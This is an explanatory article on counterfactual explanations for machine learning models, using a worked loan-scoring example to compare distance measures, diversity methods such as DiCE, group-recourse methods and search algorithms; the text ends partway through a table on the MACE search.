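# Counterfactual explanations and scenario generation for understanding and testing machine learning models

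## What a counterfactual explanation is and what it is used for

A counterfactual explanation of a machine learning model's decision describes a change to the model's input that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a survey by Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), lists lending, hiring, parole and medical treatment among the areas where such models now influence decisions about people. Many of these models are too large for anyone to follow from input to output. Finding a counterfactual explanation requires only the ability to change the model's input and observe its output. Engineers test models in much the same way when they want to find where a model fails.

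Take a bank that scores loan applications with a model small enough to compute by hand:

z = 0.04 × income + 0.5 × years in job − 1.0 × missed payments − 3

Income is in thousands of dollars, and the bank approves when the score z is at least 0. One applicant earns $40,000, has 2 years in her job and has missed 1 payment. Her score is 1.6 + 1.0 − 1.0 − 3 = −1.4, so the bank refuses. A logistic model converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives her an approval probability of about 0.20. The threshold z = 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

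What would have had to be different? Some candidates:

| Income ($1,000) | Years in job | Missed payments | z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1 | −1.4 | refuse (the actual case) |
| 75 | 2 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 40 | 4.8 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 40 | 2 | 0 | −0.4 | refuse |
| 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 | approve |

The *model* is the formula together with its threshold, and its *features* are the quantities it takes in: income, years in job, and missed payments. The *factual input* is the case whose decision is to be explained, (40, 2, 1). A *counterfactual* is an altered version of the factual input for which the model gives a different, specified output. So (75, 2, 1) is a counterfactual, but (40, 2, 0) is not, because the bank would still refuse. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the decision changes. For this model it is the plane z = 0. An extra year in the job changes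 z as much as an extra $12,500 of income, and a missed payment cancels the effect of an extra $25,000. The boundary of a neural network is usually curved and has no formula that a person could solve by hand, so finding counterfactuals for real systems requires a search.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model errs, such as a photograph that an image classifier mislabels after changes too faint to see. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, point out that DeepFool, an algorithm for producing such images, looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, and they call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". An adversarial example differs from other counterfactuals in that the model's new output is wrong, but the search can't detect this because it has no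 access to the correct answer. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after a faint change to its pixels, so the new label is a mistake. But approving an applicant who really earns $75,000 may well be right.

A *scenario* is a set of conditions, often unfolding over time, in which a system runs. For a self-driving car, it might be a wet road, a parked van and a child who steps out from behind the van. Testers vary scenarios much as one varies the applicant's income, but they can change a whole course of events.

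### The same applicant under feature importance

A more familiar kind of explanation gives each feature a weight for its importance to the prediction. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes LIME as sampling altered inputs around the factual one and fitting a simple model, such as a linear regression, to the black box's outputs for those inputs. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It switches the features one at a time from a default value to the applicant's actual value, records how much the score changes at each switch, and averages each feature's changes over the possible orders of switching, or over a sample of those orders when there are many features.

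For a weighted sum like the loan score, the order doesn't matter, and a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its difference from the default. Suppose the default is a typical applicant with an income of $60,000, 4 years in the job and no missed payments, whose score is +1.4. The refused applicant's Shapley values are −0.8 for income, −1.0 for years in the job and −1.0 for the missed payment. Together they account for the whole drop of 2.8 from the typical applicant's score to the refused applicant's.

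Unlike a counterfactual, the weights give a complete account of how each feature counted. From "approved at $75,000" alone, the applicant cannot learn that the missed payment counted against her at all. But she cannot learn from the weights what would get her a different result. Income has the smallest weight of the three, yet a higher income can reverse the refusal on its own, and clearing the missed payment cannot. She also could not work out from the weights that moving any two features to their typical values would be enough, while moving only one would not. And if the bank lowered the threshold to −0.5, every weight would stay the same, but clearing the missed payment would now get her the loan.

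Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use this difference between a score and a decision to argue against importance weights. A bank may lend to someone with a fairly high estimated chance of default if the interest rate is high enough, so explaining the estimate is not enough to explain the loan. Their first example has three yes-or-no features, all present, with the score A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3 and a positive decision at 1 or above. A3 has no influence on the decision, because it adds to the score only when A1 or A2 is present, and either of those is enough to reach the threshold. Yet A3 has the largest Shapley value, contributing 10 to the score of 22, while A1 and A2 contribute 6 each.

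Computing Shapley values for the decision instead of the score reduces A3's value to 0 and gives A1 and A2 0.5 each. But a different rule, with the score A1·A2, produces the same three values. Removing either A1 or A2 reverses the decision under that rule, while the original rule requires removing both. To distinguish such cases, Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features such that resetting all of them to chosen default values changes the decision, but resetting only some of them does not. The original rule has one explanation, {A1, A2}, and the other rule has two, {A1} and {A2}.

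These are simplified examples, and the paper acknowledges that the designers of importance weights did not intend them to explain decisions. Someone who wants to know what went into a score should still look at the weights.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1748, Hume described a cause as an object followed by another, "where, if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), he never developed the idea, and philosophers had no account of such conditionals clear enough to build on until the 1970s. David Lewis proposed the best-known theory in 1973. He held that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if A is impossible, or if some possible world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but not C. One event then depends causally on another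 if the first would not have occurred without the second.

Machine learning researchers adopted Lewis's idea of closeness, but they measure it as distance between data points rather than similarity between worlds. They also adopted, perhaps without much thought, his rule against what he called backtracking, which is reasoning from a supposed change back to how it might have come about. For example, to ask about an income of $75,000, they change the income figure and leave the years in the job at 2, regardless of what career would have produced that salary.

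Lewis's theory had difficulty with backup causes. Suppose an assassin shoots a dictator while a second assassin stands ready to fire if the first does not. The first shot clearly killed the dictator, but he would have died without it. A similar problem arises in models when either of two features is enough for the outcome, as with A1 and A2 under the original rule above. Changing only one of them makes no difference, so the explanation has to change both.

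The other philosopher the field draws on is James Woodward. He holds that an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, where the difference comes from the kind of intervention an experimenter makes. Such interventions are often hard to arrange in a physical or social process, but testing one on a model takes only one more run.

Several lines of computer science research developed this idea. Research on inverse classification looked for a meaningful change to an input that would move it into a desired class, which Verma and colleagues regard as the same goal under another name. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), Martens and Provost studied classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. A document classifier may have tens of thousands to millions of features, one for each word or phrase, so a list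 of weights is of little use. They defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the class. For one page that their model had labelled as adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" is relevant because adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

Wachter and colleagues applied the idea to automated decisions about people during a dispute over whether European data protection law contains a right to explanation. In their example, someone was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the system returned a certain score when certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other stated values and everything else had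 stayed the same. They also wrote the search for the closest case with a different score as an optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

Researchers disagree about which paper first proposed counterfactual explanations. Verma and colleagues credit the 2017 paper. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include Provost, a coauthor of the 2014 paper, credit that one and object that others have wrongly taken its framework to work only for text. The 2014 paper does contain the central definition, but its procedure only deleted words. The 2017 paper let any feature take any value, which is necessary for telling a loan applicant how much more income they would need.

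### Explaining, advising, testing

People use counterfactuals to explain a decision, to advise the person it affects, and to test the model. A counterfactual that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack. Suppose the system would not have warned him if he were a woman. This explains the warning but is useless as advice. A longer list of modest changes to his daily habits would help him more.

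A counterfactual explanation can be used to explain a decision that has already been made. Wachter and colleagues want it to help the person affected understand the decision and to give her grounds for contesting it. Suppose the refused applicant learns that she would have got the loan with $10,000 more in income and a clean payment record. If she knows that she paid every bill on time, she has an error to dispute. Explanations are also useful to people other than the person affected. In the advertising case of Martens and Provost, managers needed to know what they risked by blocking pages, and staff had to tell customers why a particular page was blocked.

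Advice is meant to give a person *recourse*, a course of action that can turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one the next time they apply. The choice of comparison matters for this purpose. "Your income is below average" may satisfy a bank manager who wants to know why the system refused someone, but for the applicant, Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest using comparison values from similar people whose applications succeeded.

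A counterfactual used to test a model can change features that a person cannot. Race is a good feature to test because nobody can act on a suggestion to change it. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to yield models biased against black students. They then generated counterfactuals showing what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. When they restricted the race variable to its two valid values, the counterfactuals for the black students in their examples all changed race to white, so the predictions for those students depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it shows only some of the dependencies behind a prediction. For bias across a whole population, Wachter and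 colleagues expect more from large-scale statistics than from explanations of single cases.

Such tests can also expose plain mistakes. Verma and colleagues recall an image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. The obvious way to test for this error is to show the classifier the same dog on grass.

### From the model to the world

Anyone who can run the model can check whether entering 75 in the income field would produce an approval. Running it cannot show whether an applicant with an income of $75,000 would get the loan and repay it, because that depends on the bank, the labour market and the applicant's household.

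Suppose the applicant finds a new job at $75,000. Her years in the job fall to 0, her score becomes 3 + 0 − 1 − 3 = −1, and the bank refuses her again. To be approved, she would need a starting salary of $100,000, or two years in the new job. The rule against backtracking made the original statement easy to compute, but it also hid the effect of changing jobs on her years in the job. Even if she gets all the inputs right, the promised approval depends on the classifier not having changed by the time she applies again, an assumption Verma and colleagues state explicitly.

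A change that raises the applicant's score may not make her more likely to repay. The coefficient on years in job reflects a pattern among past borrowers, perhaps because steady people both keep their jobs and pay their debts. If so, staying in her job until she reaches 4.8 years will improve her score but not her chance of repaying. Similarly, deleting "welcome" and five other words from a page can change the class the adult-content classifier gives it without making the site any less pornographic.

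The founding papers acknowledge this limit. Wachter and colleagues treat a counterfactual as a reason for the model's belief, and they note that beliefs "need not reflect reality". In their example, a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but has no bearing on whether it is deserved. Fernández-Loría and colleagues likewise claim only to find causes inside the computer system.

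Chou and colleagues are harsher. They reviewed the algorithms that work on any model and concluded that these lack a basis in causal theory and so report spurious correlations instead of causes and effects. The criticism is fair when a bank presents counterfactuals as advice on what its customers should change in their lives, and meeting it takes a causal model of how the features influence one another. It doesn't apply to the narrower claim that a counterfactual describes how the model behaves. If the model has learned a spurious correlation, that correlation does drive its output, and a developer would want to know about it.

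### Two meanings of robustness

Researchers use "robustness" for two largely unrelated properties. *Model robustness* is how well a model keeps performing when its inputs change. *Explanation robustness* is how well a counterfactual stays valid when the model, the data or the input changes slightly. A counterfactual is valid if it gets the desired output.

The loan example shows how a model can remain robust while the advice based on it does not. Suppose the bank retrains the model on another year of data and the constant moves from −3 to −3.2. Hardly any decisions change, and the model may handle noisy or unusual applications as well as before. But the applicant who spent that year raising her income to $75,000, with her other two inputs still at 2 and 1, now scores −0.2 and is refused again. The advice was fragile because it put her exactly on the old boundary, where the closest counterfactual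 always lies. A target of $80,000 would have just survived the retraining, but she would have had to earn $5,000 a year more than the old model required.

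## Defining the smallest change: distance, sparsity and diversity

The refused applicant could reach the decision boundary by earning $35,000 more, by staying in her job another 2.8 years, or by any number of combinations of smaller changes. Which of these is the smallest change depends on how many dollars count for as much as a year. Wachter and colleagues put that judgement into a distance function d, and look for the counterfactual x′ that solves

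min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the factual input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input x′, and y′ is the desired output. The first term, the prediction loss, is zero when the model outputs exactly y′ and grows with the square of the difference between f(x′) and y′. The second term grows as x′ moves away from x, and λ sets how much the prediction loss counts relative to distance. Training minimises a similar loss by adjusting the model's weights on fixed data, whereas this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

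For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The MAD of income is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income. For five people earning 30, 45, 60, 75 and 200 thousand dollars, the median is 60, the gaps are 30, 15, 0, 15 and 140, and the MAD is 15. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about 61, mostly because of the one person earning 200 thousand.

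Without the division, the answer would depend on the units. A $35,000 raise counts as 35 if income is in thousands of dollars, and looks far larger than 2.8 years. It counts as 0.35 if income is in hundreds of thousands, and looks smaller.

Suppose the MADs among the bank's customers are 15 for income, 3 for years in the job and 1 for missed payments. The raise is then a distance of 35/15 = 2.33 and the extra years are a distance of 2.8/3 = 0.93, so the advice is to stay in the job.

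The loan model also shows why λ has to grow. With the score z as the output and 0 as the target, the best solution at λ = 0.2 is to change nothing, because any change would add more to the distance term than it would remove from the error term. At λ = 1 the best solution is to add 2.1 years, which leaves the score at −0.33, and the bank still refuses. At λ = 10 it is to add 2.73 years, which leaves the score at −0.03. The shortfall is 1/(3λ), which never reaches zero, so Wachter and colleagues keep raising λ until the output is close enough to the target. When they asked what would give certain women a diabetes risk score of 0.5, their counterfactuals had a score of 0.51. For a loan, "close enough" could still mean a refusal, so someone has to check which side of the boundary the result is on.

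### The distance decides the advice

The L1 distance is the sum of absolute changes, and the L2, or Euclidean, distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Both appear below with the same MAD scaling, first without limits on the features and then with some limits.

| Distance and limits | Cheapest change that gets approval | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.8 more years | 0.93 |
| L2 | $3,490 more income, 1.75 more years, 0.39 fewer missed payments | 0.74 |
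| L2, whole missed payments | $4,830 more income, 2.4 more years | 0.87 |
| L1, whole missed payments, years fixed | $10,000 more income, 1 fewer missed payment | 1.67 |
| L1, years and missed payments fixed | $35,000 more income | 2.33 |

Under L1, every unit of scaled change in a feature adds the same amount to the distance, so the smallest change alters only the feature that raises the score most per unit. Here that feature is years, because one MAD of years adds 1.5 to the score, while one fewer missed payment adds 1 and one MAD of income adds 0.6. Under L2, the first small step in any feature adds almost nothing to the distance and later steps add more, so the smallest change is spread over every feature that helps. The L2 solution therefore removes 0.39 of a missed payment, even though missed payments can only change by whole numbers.

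Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in their neural network for law students' grades. The network predicted below-average results for one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With an unscaled squared Euclidean distance, the counterfactual had a grade average of 8.4, far off any normal American scale, and an exam score of 20.6. Grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, but the unscaled distance treats a one-point change in either as equal. For the same student and model, scaling by the standard deviation gave a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1, while the MAD-scaled L1 distance changed only the exam score, to 34.9.

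Scaling by the MAD also makes the distance depend on the bank's other customers. If their incomes were more varied, with a MAD of 40 instead of 15, the $35,000 raise would have a distance of 0.88 and become the smallest change, even though the applicant and the model were the same. A feature's spread across a population is also a poor guide to how hard it is for one person to change that feature. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, make this point about categories such as education, because getting another degree is hard however common each level is in the data. They settle for a distance of 1 if a category changes and 0 if it doesn't, which avoids the misleading statistics but counts a new degree as no bigger a change than any other change of category.

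So whoever chooses the distance function largely decides what advice the search produces.

### Fewer changes, and permitted ones

The L1 distance tends to give sparse counterfactuals, but it doesn't count changes. A direct sparsity penalty does:

d(x, x′) + β · (number of features changed)

When missed payments must be a whole number, the L2 solution in the table changes two features at a distance of 0.87, while changing only the years gives a distance of 0.93. Any β above about 0.07 therefore makes the single change better. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) describes sparsity and closeness as often at odds, as they are in this small example.

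The number of changed features is hard to optimise with a gradient-based search because it jumps between whole numbers and has no slope to follow. Mothilal and colleagues leave it out of the objective of DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations). After the search, DiCE resets numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, one by one, as long as the decision holds.

This repair works only if the counterfactual lies some way past the boundary. In the two-feature L2 solution, putting income back to $40,000 lowers the score to −0.19 and loses the approval. The repair can't add years to compensate, so it never finds the one-feature answer. DiCE leaves more room for the repair because it uses a different prediction loss, the hinge loss, which for a desired approval is max(0, 1 − z). In the loan model this falls to zero only at a score of 1, an approval probability of 0.73.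 The extra room requires a larger change, since reaching that score through years alone takes 4.8 more years instead of 2.8. Mothilal and colleagues chose the hinge loss over a squared loss aimed at a probability of 1, which would keep rewarding larger changes long after the decision had flipped.

Some requirements are better set as limits than as penalties. DiCE lets a user choose which features may change, or give each one a range, such as an income of no more than $200,000. For the yes-or-no race variable in the law school data, Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with each permitted value and kept the closer result. The third row of the table comes from the same procedure. The nearest approval is at a distance of 1.03 if the missed payment is cleared and 0.87 if it is not. Rounding after the search would be quicker but can undo the approval. In this case, rounding 0.39 fewer missed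 payments to none, while keeping the other two changes, gives another refusal.

A method can combine limits and penalties by adding up weighted penalties, by finding the closest counterfactual inside a permitted region, or by finding a close one first and then making it sparser. Laugel and colleagues complain that researchers argue at length for the properties they want but rarely defend how they combine them. The loan case seems to support this complaint, because β values of 0.05 and 0.1 lead to different advice and nothing in the applicant's situation determines which is correct.

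### Several counterfactuals at once

One response is to offer several counterfactuals instead of a single best one. If the applicant is about to leave her job, "stay 2.8 more years" is useless to her, however small the distance. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points and suggest that the different solutions it finds can serve as a diverse set. But the objective has no term that keeps those solutions apart, so several starts may lead to nearly the same one.

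DiCE searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, c_k together and rewards the set for being varied. It minimises

(1/k) Σ loss(f(c_i), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(c_i, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first two terms are the average prediction loss and the average distance from the factual input. K is a k × k similarity matrix whose entry for candidates i and j is 1/(1 + dist(c_i, c_j)). Each candidate has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the similarity between two candidates approaches 0 as they move apart.

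The determinant det(K) reduces this table to one number. If each candidate is an arrow of length 1, and similar candidates point in similar directions, the determinant is the square of the volume the arrows span. Two identical candidates make that volume zero, however different the others are. The average pairwise distance could still be high despite the duplicates, because one remote candidate can raise it.

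For two candidates a distance d apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². DiCE averages the scaled changes over the features instead of adding them, so in the loan case each distance is a third of the earlier figure. Compare two pairs, all of whose members lie exactly on the boundary and so have the same prediction loss:

| Pair (income, years, missed payments) | Average distance from applicant | Distance apart | det(K) | 0.5 × average distance − det(K) |
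|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 4.8, 1) and (41, 4.72, 1) | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| (40, 4.8, 1) and (75, 2, 1) | 0.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 | −0.50 |

The last column uses the weights Mothilal and colleagues chose by trial, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, and lower is better. The second pair scores better, although its members are further from the applicant on average. It gives her a choice between waiting and earning more, while the first pair repeats the same advice. The determinant can't exceed 1, so beyond a certain point, moving the candidates further apart improves the score little, and the added distance penalty outweighs the gain.

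DiCE measures diversity only as distance between feature values. It treats waiting 2.8 years and waiting 8 years as fairly different suggestions (a determinant of 0.60), but someone who can't wait 2.8 years has no use for the second. Laugel and colleagues found many definitions of diversity in the literature, some of them conflicting, based on different assumptions about what users need.

The formulation is still in use, however. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) presents DiCE's definition as background, and *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) uses DiCE as a baseline. The latter writes the objective with sums over the candidates instead of averages. With the weights held fixed, this makes diversity count for less as the set grows, because the sums grow and the determinant doesn't.

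### One explanation for many people

A bank deciding whether to use a model at all needs to know what refused applicants in general would have to do to be approved, and whether this differs between groups. Thousands of separate counterfactuals would be a poor way to find out. Suppose a second refused applicant has an income of $60,000, a score of −0.6 and otherwise the same record as the first. She needs 1.2 more years in her job, and the first applicant needs 2.8. A single fixed change could be 2.8 years, which works for both but more than doubles what the second has to do, or 1.2 years, which leaves the first refused. Methods for groups differ mainly in how they trade off coverage, the share of people a change helps, against the size of the change.

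*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduces AReS, which summarises the changes for a whole population in a short list of if-then rules. An outer condition picks out a subgroup, such as foreign workers, and inner rules give the changes for its members, for example "if years in the job are below 3, raise them to 5 or more". The recommended change therefore depends on which rule applies to a person. AReS chooses the list that maximises a weighted sum of four terms, which reward few failures when people follow the rules, many people covered, use of features that are easy to change, and small changes. Hard limits on the number of rules, the number of subgroups and the length of a condition keep the list readable. If the list may hold only one rule, and its condition describes one person completely, the problem reduces to finding an individual counterfactual.

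AReS also replaces the spread of a feature with a judgement of how hard it is to change. Experts compare two features at a time, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model for paired comparisons, converts their answers into a difficulty score for each feature. If three in four experts say that income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts, the two scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. These scores reflect what an applicant cares about better than the MAD does. But Rawal and Lakkaraju generated the comparisons at random in their experiments, so the results don't show whether real experts' answers would produce sensible scores.

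*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) uses one direction of change for the whole group but lets its size vary. Each person's counterfactual is x + kδ, where δ is the shared direction and k is the smallest multiple that changes that person's decision. In the example, the direction is "more years in the job". One applicant needs 2.8 more years and the other needs 1.2, so both get their loans with an average increase of 2 years instead of 2.8. The method tries many directions with the size of the change fixed, keeps the direction that changes the most decisions, and then finds each person's k.

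Ley and colleagues show that multiplying a change δ in a categorical feature by a number k amounts to applying rules that switch one category to another. For example, suppose housing is coded as three 0-or-1 columns for renting, owning and living with parents, and δ adds 0, 0.5 and 0.3 to them. After adding k times δ, the method picks the column with the largest value. Renters become owners once k exceeds 2, and people living with their parents become owners once it exceeds 5. A larger k adds more rules, all leading to the same category.

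The varying sizes are meant for audits. If one group seems to need larger changes for recourse than another, the model may be biased, or the method may have found a needlessly large change for that group. Comparisons between groups are safe only when the changes are as small as possible and the method finds one that works for nearly everyone.

Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *GLANCE*, object that a direction isn't yet an action, because if each person has a separate k, one direction can turn into as many different instructions as there are people. They look instead for at most s fixed actions that help as many people as possible with the smallest average change. The average covers only the people who succeed, so it isn't enough on its own to judge an action. The 1.2-year action, for example, has a low average because it fails the first applicant.

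An action that works well for a group also may not be the best one for anyone in it. If a different model required two more years of one person and $20,000 more income of another, the only single action that worked for both would combine the two changes. Picking the most common individual counterfactuals would never produce it. Kavouras and colleagues therefore group people by the changes that work for them as well as by their features. They also distinguish between letting each person take the smallest action that works, where the result describes the model or a policy for everybody, and assigning an action to each subgroup, as AReS does, which can guide help aimed at particular people.

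A distributional counterfactual changes a whole collection of inputs at once. *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport* (2024) compares collections by optimal transport, which measures the least total movement needed to turn one into the other. This distance doesn't track individuals, so if two applicants swapped incomes, it would be zero even though each applicant had changed a lot. It is therefore useful for questions about a portfolio of loans, but not for advising either applicant. *DISCOVER* (2026) splits the distance into contributions from individual rows and edits only the few that matter most. This restores something like sparsity, except that it limits how many people change instead of how many features.

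### Which properties can hold together

All these objectives trade one desirable property against another. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) identify which conflicts among nine properties a better objective could remove, assuming that every feature has finitely many values. They treat an explanation as either a set of feature values the case would need to lose or a set it would need to gain.

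| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | The explanation contains only values the case has |
| Coreness | It contains only values shared by all cases with that decision |
| Sceptical validity | Replacing exactly those values, by any others, always changes the decision |
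| Novelty | It contains only values the case lacks |
| Strong validity | No case with those values gets the original decision |
| Weak validity | Putting those values into this case changes its decision |

They prove that success cannot hold together with any of these seven combinations: non-triviality and coreness; feasibility and sceptical validity; novelty and strong validity; feasibility and weak validity; non-triviality, feasibility and novelty; non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility; non-triviality, equivalence and novelty. All other combinations are attainable, except those that violate simple implications between the properties, such as strong validity implying weak validity.

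Success, the requirement that a method always return an explanation, appears in all seven conflicts. Without it, the other eight requirements are compatible, but only trivially, because a method that never returns an explanation satisfies them all.

A refused case can have a counterfactual even when no set of values it lacks would guarantee approval. This happens with a model that approves a case only when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present. A refused case with neither feature would be approved if it gained either one, but neither feature guarantees approval, because the model refuses cases with both. Nor can all refused cases share an explanation made only of values they lack, because no value is absent from both the case with neither feature and the case with both. A bank may therefore be unable to write a single letter to all refused applicants that lists only things each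 reader doesn't have.

Amgoud and Cooper show that the properties define five types of counterfactual, and that every method for picking the closest input with a different decision produces the weakest type. These explanations have novelty and weak validity, and they always exist, but they guarantee a new decision only for this one case with everything else unchanged. Advice to earn $75,000 therefore carries no guarantee if the applicant has to change jobs to do it. Replacing L1 with L2, or MADs with expert costs, changes which explanation of this type is chosen but can't by itself provide a stronger guarantee.

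The stronger types include "necessary reasons", which are values for which any replacement changes the decision. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, a model recommends the beach on every hot day and never otherwise, so "because it is hot" is a complete answer. They infer from earlier psychological research that people would prefer such reasons because they are short, but they didn't test this. Many cases have no such reason. The nine properties don't include minimality, diversity or actionability, so the theorems don't establish how far closeness, sparsity and diversity can be reconciled.

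## Search methods for finding a counterfactual

The methods available for finding a counterfactual depend largely on how much of the model the searcher can see. The bank's engineers can read every weight, while an outside auditor may only be able to submit applications and see the decisions.

### How surveys sort the methods

For each algorithm, Verma and colleagues first record whether it needs the complete model, its gradients (how fast the output changes as each feature changes), or only its predictions. Their early review covered 39 papers, and *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues, 2024) extended it to over 350. Of the 29 algorithms in the early version's main table, 8 need the complete model, 9 need gradients, 10 need only predictions, and 2 can work with either gradients or predictions.

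In *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022) also classify more than 50 algorithms by the access they require, with an extra level for models that reveal class probabilities. They then sort the algorithms by computational tool: gradient-based optimisation, models trained to produce counterfactuals, searches that split the space into regions, logical verification, and heuristics. They think a bank is unlikely to give a third party its training data, its model's parameters or even unlimited queries, so many of these algorithms will only run inside the bank.

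Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, sort methods by type of model instead, because each type leads to a different mathematical problem. They also note that scaling distances by the MAD requires the training data, so a search that does this is not purely black-box, even if it only queries the model. Stepin, Alonso and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods*, include theoretical accounts of explanation in their taxonomy and examine how far the algorithms rest on them.

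The surveys agree that no method is best at everything. In *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, Guidotti (2022) sorts methods by search approach and finds none that can guarantee minimality, actionability, stability, diversity, discriminative power and a short running time together. Karimi and colleagues describe a trade-off between optimality, running time, access and coverage, which is how many people get a plausible counterfactual when one exists.

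The most recent classification is in *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing 27 algorithms. It extends Karimi and colleagues' classification to six families: gradient-based optimisation, constraint and logic-based methods, derivative-free search, surrogate-assisted optimisation, instance-based search and representation learning.

### Following the gradient

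A gradient method treats the search as a walk downhill on the loss. At each step it computes how the loss would change with each feature and moves all the features a little in the direction that lowers it. In outline, with every feature scaled by its MAD:

```
x′ ← x
λ ← 1,  step ← 0.1
target ← a score slightly past the boundary
repeat
    repeat a fixed number of times
        loss ← λ · (score(x′) − target)² + squared distance(x, x′)
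        x′ ← x′ − step × gradient of loss at x′
    if the model gives x′ the desired decision, return x′
    λ ← 2λ,  step ← step / 2
until λ reaches its limit
return "nothing found"
```

With a target score of 0.1, the first step adds $2,700 to the refused applicant's income and 1.35 years to her time in the job, and removes 0.3 of a missed payment. Her score rises from −1.4 to −0.32. Further steps raise it only to −0.23, where it settles. With λ = 2 it settles at −0.08, and with λ = 4 it just passes 0.

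The step has to shrink as λ grows. With λ = 4 and the original step of 0.1, each move would overshoot the lowest point and land about twice as far from it on the other side, so the search would never converge. Artelt and Hammer suggest standard optimisers such as BFGS, which set the length of each step automatically.

For a linear model and a convex distance, the loss has a single minimum, so a step-by-step search can't get stuck at a worse one. Artelt and Hammer avoid this search altogether by requiring the score to reach the boundary as a hard constraint. The problem then becomes a linear program under the MAD-scaled L1 distance and a convex quadratic program under L2, both of which standard software solves exactly. This method covers logistic regression, linear support vector machines and softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes. Quadratic discriminant analysis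 fits a Gaussian distribution to each class, which gives curved boundaries and a non-convex problem. An equivalent convex problem exists for two classes, but Artelt and Hammer use an approximation for more than two.

On a neural network, gradient search ends at a local minimum, and the result doesn't show whether a closer counterfactual exists elsewhere. Gradient methods also need a nonzero gradient, but a decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A logistic model has a similar problem if the search uses its probability instead of its score. An applicant with a score of −10 has an approval probability of about 0.00005, and the slope of the probability with respect to the score is just as small.

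Gradient-based search also handles categorical features poorly. If the model codes housing as separate 0-or-1 columns, a gradient step can set both "renter" and "owner" to 0.5, which is not a valid category. The search can also miss a counterfactual that exists, so finding nothing doesn't prove that there is none.

### Solvers that can prove an answer

An integer programming solver can tell these two cases apart. It needs the complete model, because it takes the model, the distance and the limits on the features as explicit formulas. Ustun and colleagues used this approach for linear classifiers in 2018, and their method can hold chosen features fixed and set a hard limit on how many features may change.

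Suppose the bank wants the closest approval under L2 and the number of missed payments must be whole. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and finds the closest answer, a fractional one at a distance of 0.74. No whole-number answer can be closer, because it must meet the same limits plus one more. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. Leaving the missed payment in place gives a distance of 0.87, and clearing it gives at least 1.03, so 0.87 is the proven minimum. On larger problems, this procedure, called branch and bound, avoids most of the work by discarding any branch whose bound is already worse than the best answer found so far.

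If income and years in the job were both fixed, the solver would report that no counterfactual exists, since clearing the missed payment only brings the score to −0.4. The applicant would then know that she has no recourse, whereas after a failed gradient search a counterfactual might still exist.

MACE, an algorithm that Karimi and other colleagues published in 2019, turns the search into a series of yes-or-no questions. It writes the model and the limits as a logical formula and asks a solver whether any input within a given distance gets the desired decision. It then halves the range of possible distances with each answer. Under the L1 distance, and starting from a known approval within a distance of 2, the loan search would run as follows:

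| Is there an approval within this distance? | Answer | The minimum lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 and 1 |
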